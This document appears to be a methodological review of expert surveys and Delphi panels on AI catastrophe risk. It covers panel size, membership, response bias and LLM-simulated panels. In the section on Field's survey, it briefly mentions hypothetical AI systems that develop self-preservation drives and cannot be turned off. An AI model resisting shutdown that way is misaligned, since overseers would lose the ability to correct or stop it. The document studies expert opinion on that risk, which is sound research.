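Agreement ratings would not have shown how large respondents thought the risk was. A government that compares AI with other dangers needs to know how likely each one is as well as how bad. A 2 percent chance of losing 800 million people means 16 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance means 80 million. An answer of "weakly agree" can't be used in that calculation. Agreement ratings also can't be used to work out AI's share of all catastrophic risk, which LEAP estimated, or how fast the risk builds up between 2030 and 2100.

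Forecasts that turn out to be wrong can also show who knew more. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported just over 3 hours for an Anthropic model. The tournament's forecasts for 2030 will allow a similar check. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to see whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risks, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

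For catastrophe itself, this advantage is small. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, a forecast of 2 percent will have a squared error of 0.0004 and a forecast of 10 percent will have one of 0.01. The lower forecast scores better, but we can't tell from a single outcome that it was the better judgement, because even if the true chance were 10 percent, there would be no catastrophe nine times out of ten.

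Numerical forecasts of quantities, such as money or dates, can also separate panellists' disagreement from their individual uncertainty, whereas a spread of agreement ratings shows only the disagreement. Suppose one panellist expects cybercrime losses of $40 billion and another expects $60 billion, each with a standard deviation of $10 billion. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. The variance between them is also 100, because each is 10 away from their shared average of 50. Uncertainty and disagreement then each account for half of the total variation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this division across all its questions.

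An agreement scale suits questions of value or policy, where there is no event to forecast. Karger suspects that experts and superforecasters who differ tenfold on the risk might still agree that AI companies should be liable for the harm they cause. The only way to find out is to ask them about the policy. People who refuse to give a probability because they think any number would be invented can also answer on an agreement scale. A survey that accepts only numbers excludes them, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of the field.

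The statements still need careful definitions. A commenter on the forum post *Research idea* noticed that economists on a standing panel, who rate their agreement with policy statements, very often complain about the wording. A typical statement is that something "would greatly increase" something else, with "greatly" left undefined. The commenter also saw economists struggle with statements about a single cost or benefit of a policy when they thought that effect unimportant.

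Exact definitions have a drawback too, because they can exclude closely related events. In LEAP's survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anyone who had agreed that "governments will soon restrict advanced AI" could claim to have been right, but the suspension did not count under LEAP's definition because Anthropic had already released both models.

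## How much do a panel's size and make-up decide its answer?

Two panels can give different answers to the same question because they have different members. Some of that difference is due to chance, and a larger panel reduces it. The rest depends on whom the organisers invite and who accepts, and adding more people of the same kind won't change that part.

### What a margin of error leaves out

Suppose organisers pick 30 names at random from a list of all machine learning researchers, everyone answers, and 60 percent agree with a statement. If *p* is the share who agree and *n* is the number of people, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 18 points here. The true share could easily be anywhere from 42 to 78 percent, so the organisers can't say that most researchers agree. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and with 272 people it falls to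 about 6 points.

Many Delphi panels are smaller than 30. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* gives 8 to 20 as the most common range, and *From Opinions to Outcomes* cites a review in which the median panel had 17 members. A panel of 17 would have a margin of 23 points. Large panels can also have few members answering a particular question. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, between 34 and 163 people could rate any one risk, so the margin for a 60 percent result would be 8 to 16 points, not 6.

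All these margins assume random selection. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) point out in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel* that Delphi organisers choose panellists for their knowledge, and the formula doesn't cover the errors this can cause. Suppose 40 percent of a field agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe, but people who agree are three times as likely to end up on the panel, because organisers know them or because they care enough to accept. About 67 percent of the panel will then agree. The organisers would report a margin of 17 percentage points with 30 panellists and 2 with 3,000, so the larger panel would make the result look much more precise without bringing it closer to 40 percent.

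Feedback between rounds also makes the calculated margin too small. If 30 panellists' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin on their mean is about 7 points. If they all then move halfway towards that mean, the calculated margin falls to under 4, although a second panel's mean would differ from this one's by just as much. Organisers should therefore calculate margins from the first round. The intervals that Saeri and colleagues published would be too narrow to the extent that feedback drew their panellists together.

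### How many people make a stable panel

*Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of panel size using three large Delphi studies in health research, with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. The team drew 1,000 random samples of each size tested from the first-round answers and counted how many items had the same median rating in the sample as in the full panel.

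| People in the sample | Items with the same median as the full panel |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 40 | 76% |
| 60 | 81% |
| 200 | 90% |

A panel of 20 would have given a different median for about a third of the items, though some of the differences were probably small on scales of nine or ten points. Manyara and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 participants, since going from 80 to 160 raised the share of matching medians by only 3 percentage points. They also suggest that 20 to 30 people per professional group may be enough, which seems optimistic because samples of that size matched only 64 to 77 percent of the medians.

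The number of panelists needed depends on how much people disagree. In one of the three studies, samples of 80 methodologists or clinicians matched 86 percent of their group's medians, but samples of 80 researchers matched only 73 percent. Experts disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so a panel on it probably needs more people than a panel on how to report a clinical trial.

Organisers of small panels often cite Akins and colleagues, who concluded that 23 experts were enough. These experts rated 54 patient safety items from 1 to 4. When the researchers resampled the ratings 1,000 and 2,000 times, the averages hardly changed. But resampling only reuses the answers of the same 23 people, so the averages were bound to stay close to the originals, however unrepresentative the panel was.

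The resampling reproduced the panel's uncertainty without reducing it. For the first item, the 1,000 resampled averages had a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is what the ordinary formula gives for the uncertainty of the original average (0.568 divided by the square root of 23). The 95 percent interval shrank from between 3.39 and 3.88 to between 3.63 and 3.65 only because the calculation treated each resample as if it were another expert.

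A better reason to trust that panel is that only about 100 people in the United States met its strict entry criteria, so its 23 members were nearly a quarter of everyone who qualified. This reason would not apply to any panel of 23 machine learning researchers, because the field is so large that a single survey has collected 2,778 answers.

### The same task with new panels

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested what happens when organisers recruit new panels, which resampling can't show. They studied a relative of the Delphi method that medical researchers use to judge when a procedure is appropriate. For each of two procedures, they set up three separate panels of nine experts, chosen by stratified random sampling from specialist societies' nominees. The three panels rated the same patient descriptions from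 1 to 9, and the researchers used the final ratings to classify the procedure as inappropriate or necessary for each patient.

| Classification | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring blood flow to the heart: inappropriate or not | 94 to 96% | 0.52 |
| Restoring blood flow to the heart: necessary or not | 92 to 93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy: inappropriate or not | 70 to 88% | 0.51 |

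Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It can be mediocre even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two panels each call 5 percent of cases inappropriate at random. They would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5 percent of cases, because both would say "not inappropriate" nearly every time. If two real panels with the same 5 percent rate agree on 95 percent of cases, they exceed chance by 4.5 percentage points out of a possible 9.5, which gives a kappa of 0.47.

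When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100 percent, or roughly twofold, between panels, while the share classed as necessary varied by 20 percent. The researchers concluded that the criteria could help to compare populations but should not be the sole basis for deciding a patient's care.

Panels that worked entirely by post agreed with panels that met in person (kappas from 0.57 to 0.76) about as well as panels using the same format agreed with each other. Changing a panel's format therefore seems to add little to the disagreement that comes from changing its members.

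These panels also had the best possible chance of agreeing, because they were selected from the same lists by the same procedure. Other repeat studies kept the type of expert constant too. *The Delphi technique* (Duffield, 1993) used two panels of nurses who were managers or worked in management education, and *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* used only physicians as raters. No one appears to have repeated a Delphi study of AI catastrophe with a second panel of any type.

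### The same statements in three professions

The next best thing is a survey that reports different kinds of expert separately. Severin Field did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 of them (about 10 percent) responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Others were PhD students or Field's contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey and in which Field was then a fellow.

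Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked in AI safety. These percentages are more consistent with a total of 86 people than with all 111 respondents, and only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire. Many respondents therefore probably never stated their profession.

Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then turned the top nine into the statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" in the table means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

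| Statement, shortened | All who agree | Safety, mean | Academic, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
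| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

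A panel's make-up would affect its answer much more for some of these statements than for others. Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated, but less than 0.4 apart on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents from industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

Respondents' answers to different questions were also correlated. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals tended to think that people could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Field describes two world views, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". If organisers recruit too many people from one side, they will therefore shift all the related results in the same direction, and readers may mistake that consistency for confirmation.

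### Ignorance, or a lack of interest?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values) or had only heard the name. The share was 63 percent for instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

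Respondents who knew less about these ideas also tended to worry less. Among those who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described AI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies". A sceptic who is thinking only of that scenario hasn't rejected the argument about instrumental convergence, which doesn't require AI to be conscious or malicious.

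The causation could also run the other way and produce the same correlation. A researcher who starts to worry about catastrophe will read about it, pick up the vocabulary, and perhaps move into the field, while one who finds the idea silly has little reason to learn what "coherent extrapolated volition" means.

The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Safety researchers alone might produce most of this correlation, because they both know the terms and take the risk seriously. If they averaged 3.5 on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, everyone else averaged 1.2, and the overall standard deviation was 1.4, the correlation would be about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference to opinion within either group. This calculation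 uses the survey's actual ratings for "overstated" and counts safety researchers as 9 percent of the sample, but the familiarity averages are invented. Anyone with the raw data could recalculate the correlation without the safety researchers.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

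The warnings changed fewer minds than we would expect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism. However, participants read for under five minutes, which doesn't make someone familiar with a literature, and with around 20 people per text the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause, because its sceptics hardly changed their views after weeks of argument. Most of them were superforecasters, though, and machine learning researchers might respond differently.

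Some of Field's respondents evidently understood what they had read and thought it was badly reasoned. One objected that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another called it "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Most respondents barely knew the term for the argument that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, yet 51 percent expected such drives to emerge. People can reach or reject the idea without knowing the term, so a vocabulary test may be a poor measure of whether they have considered it.

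Which explanation is right matters in practice for a Delphi panel. If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, organisers could recruit ordinary machine learning researchers, give them good briefing material, and expect their answers to move towards those of the specialists. If concern comes before familiarity, briefing won't change answers much, and the result will depend largely on whom the organisers invite.

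### One set of ratings, two majorities

The ratings for "catastrophic risks are generally overstated" show how much a panel's answer can depend on who is invited. A panel's mean rating is the sum of *w* × *m* over all groups, where *w* is a group's share of the panel and *m* is its mean rating. The two panels below differ only in the groups' shares.

| | Mean rating | Equal thirds | A mix closer to the field |
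|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 1.57 | 33.3% | 2% |
| Academics | 3.27 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Industry | 3.57 | 33.3% | 38% |
| Panel mean | | 2.80 | 3.35 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3, so the first panel leans towards disagreeing that the risks are overstated and the second leans towards agreeing, although nobody has changed their mind. An organiser might choose equal thirds for balance, and many readers would think that fair. The second mix is only a guess at the field's make-up. If the ratio of academics to industry researchers stays the same, the mean crosses the midpoint when safety researchers make up about 21 percent of the panel.

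The figure of 1.57 must come from about seven people, since all nine of the survey's averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, to within rounding. (The averages for industry fit 14 people in the same way.) If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, their mean would have been 2.14, and the mean for the panel of equal thirds would have been 2.99, almost exactly neutral. Because most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, they may also have been more alike than seven safety researchers chosen at random.

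Reweighting can correct the proportions between groups, but not biased selection within them. If the academics who answered Field's email were more interested in AI risk than the roughly 90 percent of people who didn't, giving academics more weight would leave that bias in the result.

It also requires a decision about what the panel is for. To describe what the field thinks, organisers should weight each group by its share of the field. To estimate the danger, they might reasonably give more weight to people who have studied it, but that assumes studying the danger makes people more accurate, which is part of what sceptics dispute.

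### Fifty-nine people at a summit

A survey from February 2026 shows the effect of recruiting only people already concerned about the risk. The organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent.

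The answers had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the usual formula gives a margin of about 6 points on the mean. The survey is therefore a fairly precise measure of what people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe think. But people who put the chance at 0.1 percent rarely choose that work, and the lowest answer was 5 percent. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that the risks deserved their attention.

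Even this group may not represent AI safety as a whole. One critic guessed that the type of people invited accounted for perhaps 30 percent of the thinking in the field. Another named several camps they thought the description left out, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The first critic also objected that attendees had received memos by prominent community members arguing for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, after which 73 percent of respondents favoured more such work. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

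Although the respondents shared a concern, their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. Some of the spread came from different readings of "disempowerment". One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future.

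### Two groups in one workshop

Panels become very small when the subject requires two kinds of expertise. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 people who knew about both AI and cybersecurity to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and seven finished. The team had divided them into two groups and tried to make the groups alike by including people from the public and private sectors in each and separating colleagues from the same organisation.

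The experts looked at five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each one, they estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with help from a language model that could solve that puzzle but none of the harder ones. The team told them that the chance without a model was 25 percent. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and each group held its own discussion.

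| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A, final mean | Group B, final mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, Group A thought the model would nearly triple the criminals' chances, and Group B thought it would raise them by half. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that supplies it would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real attacks are messy and that success at tidy puzzles is a poor guide to them. Both arguments are sensible, and either might have persuaded the other group if they had heard it.

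Discussion seems to have strengthened the difference. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40 to 55 percent after talking to two colleagues who had said 55 and 60. After the discussion, a member of Group B wrote that they should pay less attention to how hard a task was and more to whether it resembled a real network. The last three rows of the table come from three people in Group A and two in Group B, because the team excluded two experts who had misread the question. With so few people, moving one to the other group could have changed both results. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, and cite Akins and colleagues to defend it.

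### Nine experts on ransomware

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, followed in December 2025. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team calls them a convenience sample, meaning people it was able to get. Three of the nine named participants in the earlier workshop are among this paper's authors, which suggests how few people know both subjects.

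The nine panelists estimated how AI of different abilities would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small company, in two rounds separated by a discussion. They agreed fairly well on the probability that each step would succeed. They differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and these differences grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

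On a panel of nine, each person contributes about 11 percent of the result, so individual quirks matter. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, as if AI would hinder the attackers. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. When the team combined everything into a total for expected losses, some very high values pulled the mean above the middle half of the results. Replacing one expert could have changed that mean substantially.

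### Panels of language models

Recruiting is so hard that researchers have begun to simulate experts. In the ransomware study, the team also gave the task to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented cybersecurity specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Such gaps compound when the team multiplies the four parts of the risk. If three of the four are half as large, the total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the model's.

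Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole procedure in *Scalable Delphi*, using language models as both panellists and organiser. (Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study.) They repeated the malware workshop with five simulated experts and compared the results with those of the two human groups. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

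This result is striking, but the standard of comparison is low, because the human "panels" were the two groups in the table above, with at most four people in one and three in the other. Agreement with Group A also means disagreement with Group B. If GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from A, and A was 16.6 points from B, then GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from B. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were on average 12.8 points higher than even Group A's. So the choice of model affected the answer, much as the choice of group did.

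Using different invented experts also adds little variety to a simulated panel if they all run on the same model. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the first answers of different experts on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those of the same expert on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between experts fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. If the errors of every pair of panellists have a correlation of ρ, then *n* panellists are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, five are equivalent to about 1.1. The same formula applies to human panellists, whose errors can be correlated because they trained in the same place and read the same papers.

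Simulated panels can be useful. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how well AI systems would score on three cybersecurity tests for which the actual scores were known, and the two strongest models were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. A simulated panel is also easy to rerun with a clearer question. When the models gave estimates of ransom payments that looked too low, the researchers saw from the models' written reasoning that the instructions were ambiguous. Rewording the instructions largely closed the gap.

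The models did worst on the kind of question most like those about AI catastrophe. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which human experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. Both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres for 2050 under strong warming, compared with the experts' 120. The two models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

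## Do panel results match the views of the wider research community?

Two large surveys of researchers can help check whether a panel's views are typical of the field. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked for their single biggest worry about AI. Only about 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk.

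The two results seem to contradict each other, and the teams have criticised each other's methods. Most of the people invited to each survey never answered, which is also a problem with Delphi panels.

### Writing to everyone who published

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025) describes how AI Impacts found its respondents. The team listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 92 percent of them and wrote to every address. About 1,600 emails bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15 percent) answered at least one question.

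Nobody had to judge who was an expert, and the team tried to keep people's opinions about risk from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, because a pilot had shown that many more people replied when offered money. The team also sent at least four reminders.

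Each respondent saw one of three extinction questions, assigned at random. Each also saw a question about how likely various long-run outcomes would be, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
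| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 5% | 38% |

The mean for the first question was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median.

These figures are now three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results, which Grace said in the group's FAQ in October 2025 were coming soon. Opinion may have changed since 2023. That year, 35 percent of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two questions differ too much to measure a change, but the answers give some reason not to treat the 2023 figures as current.

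### One worry each

The London team drew on a broader population. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers, without offering payment, whose papers were posted between 2020 and early 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Besides machine learning researchers, this group included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

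Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote a reply to the question about their greatest worry. The team sorted the replies into about 50 categories, with up to three for each reply. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent of replies, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk ranked 16th at 3.4 percent, or about 126 people.

This is compatible with a median of 5 percent, because the two teams measured different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which she may regard as certain. AI Impacts' own respondents answered similarly. Of the 1,345 whom the team asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, 86 percent said that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong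 goals was not among the top five.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still see a 5 percent risk of extremely bad outcomes. In the London survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a study by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits.

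The 3.4 percent for existential risk also depends on how finely the team sorted the replies. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "disempowerment" (1.0), "advanced AI" (2.0) and unspecified "safety" (1.6) separately. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, which would be more than any single category on the list. But many worries about control have nothing to do with extinction, and other categories could also be merged, since nearly 25 percent of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

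These results are still in some tension. A 5 percent chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so someone who took that estimate seriously might be expected to put extinction first. Perhaps many respondents did not hold the 5 percent figure very firmly, or perhaps they believed it but worried more about the next few years, since the extinction questions either had no deadline or allowed a century. Neither team asked the same people both questions, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

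### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI Impacts framed its survey "in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that the survey treats researchers as people with special knowledge of the future, that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are, and that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited had similar complaints, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many took the perspective of people who expect disaster. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would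 happen.

The objection to forecasting is sound if the aim is to estimate the danger. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that the experts' predictions are often inconsistent and that the figures are rough estimates. But she thinks they can also be used to test the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which only requires respondents to report their own opinions.

O'Donovan and colleagues' claim that the survey did not allow for other ways of framing risk or concern is less well supported. Its eleven scenarios included inequality, biased systems and authoritarian rule. About half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks before anything that mentioned extinction.

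As for the organisation's reputation, Grace varied the names and logos on the invitations in 2022, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long associated with warnings about AI. Before the later reminders, every combination of logos drew responses from 8 or 9 percent of people. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. The similar response rates also don't rule out an effect on who replied, because the logos could have attracted some people and put off an equal number of others.

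Grace's main criticism of the London survey is its low response rate, which she puts at 4 percent and O'Donovan and colleagues put at 7.6 percent. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the higher one counts everyone who started the survey. A fair comparison has to count the same things for both teams, including bounced emails.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
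| Emails sent | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts kept partial answers, so its analysis included more people than finished the survey. Its response rate was at least twice as high on any of these measures.

The higher response rate does little to reduce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. This bias equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups. If the groups differ by 10 percentage points, the result is off by 8.5 points with a 15 percent response rate and by 9.6 points with a 4.3 percent rate. At response rates this low, the size of the bias depends almost entirely on how much the groups differ.

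Grace also points out that the London team excluded 20 percent of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they used only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, so the exclusions were probably an ethical requirement. Grace complains that they did not explain how they chose their population, but the March 2026 paper, which appeared after she wrote, describes the procedure.

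Her strongest point is that AI Impacts tried to measure non-response bias and the London team apparently did not. O'Donovan and colleagues say only that they can assume some self-selection.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84 percent.

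Most of these imbalances would have little effect on the median. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5 percent on the extinction questions. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, so having more of them would, if anything, raise the overall median. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up about a tenth of either group.

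Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation and suggested to Scientific American that junior people with less email would be more likely to reply. The citation figures support this, but seniority had only a modest effect on opinion. Overall, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those with at least 20 years in their field.

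None of this shows whether opinions about AI risk affected who replied. Grace's best evidence comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent among those who had thought about this "a little" or "very little", the same as for the whole group, and 9 percent among those who had thought about it a lot. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have filled in a survey to raise the alarm, so campaigners don't explain why the median is as high as 5 percent.

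(One table in the paper appears to show a far larger effect of thought, with 71 percent of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. It must contain an error, because another table puts the same group's median for the same question at 5 percent.)

This test detects an excess of worried people well but can easily miss a shortage of unworried ones. Dietterich, for example, has presumably thought about the subject a great deal, so his absence would not change the results for people who have thought about it little. Respondents who had barely considered the question may also have been the most likely to enter a convenient round number.

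AI Impacts' records put a limit on how many people could have left as Dietterich did. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. If all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent, including them would lower the share who gave at least 10 percent from 38 to about 32 percent. Another 15,189 people with working addresses never opened the survey, and their reasons are almost entirely unknown. In 2024 the team added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

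### How far could the true figure be from 38 percent?

One way to handle missing answers is to assume nothing about them and calculate the range of possible results. If a share *r* of a population responds and a share *s* of the respondents hold an opinion, then the share of the whole population that holds it is between *rs*, if every non-respondent disagrees, and *rs* + (1 − *r*), if every non-respondent agrees.

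In the AI Impacts survey, 15 percent of the invited researchers responded, and 38 percent of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Respondents with this opinion made up 5.7 percent of everyone invited (0.15 × 38). The 85 percent who did not respond could all share the opinion or all reject it, so without further assumptions, the survey shows only that between 6 and 91 percent of the invited researchers hold it. These limits hardly change if they are calculated from the questions that asked directly about extinction, where the shares were 41 to 51 percent.

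The extremes are implausible because they require 15,000 people to all hold the same view on a subject on which other people disagree. Less extreme assumptions narrow the range considerably.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of them who give at least 10% | Share of all invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 6 to 91% |
| The opinion is between half and twice as common as among respondents | 19 to 76% | 22 to 70% |
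| The opinion affects responding no more than working in industry did | 23 to 62% | 25 to 59% |
| They are within 10 points of respondents | 28 to 48% | 30 to 47% |
| They are the same as respondents | 38% | 38% |

The third assumption uses the largest imbalance that Grace and colleagues measured. A person's opinion about the subject of a survey could easily have more effect than their employer on whether they respond, which would make the range too narrow. But the invitation concealed that the survey was about risk, so most people had little chance to decide on that basis. A range of roughly 25 to 60 percent seems reasonable, though it depends as much on judgement about the invitation as on data.

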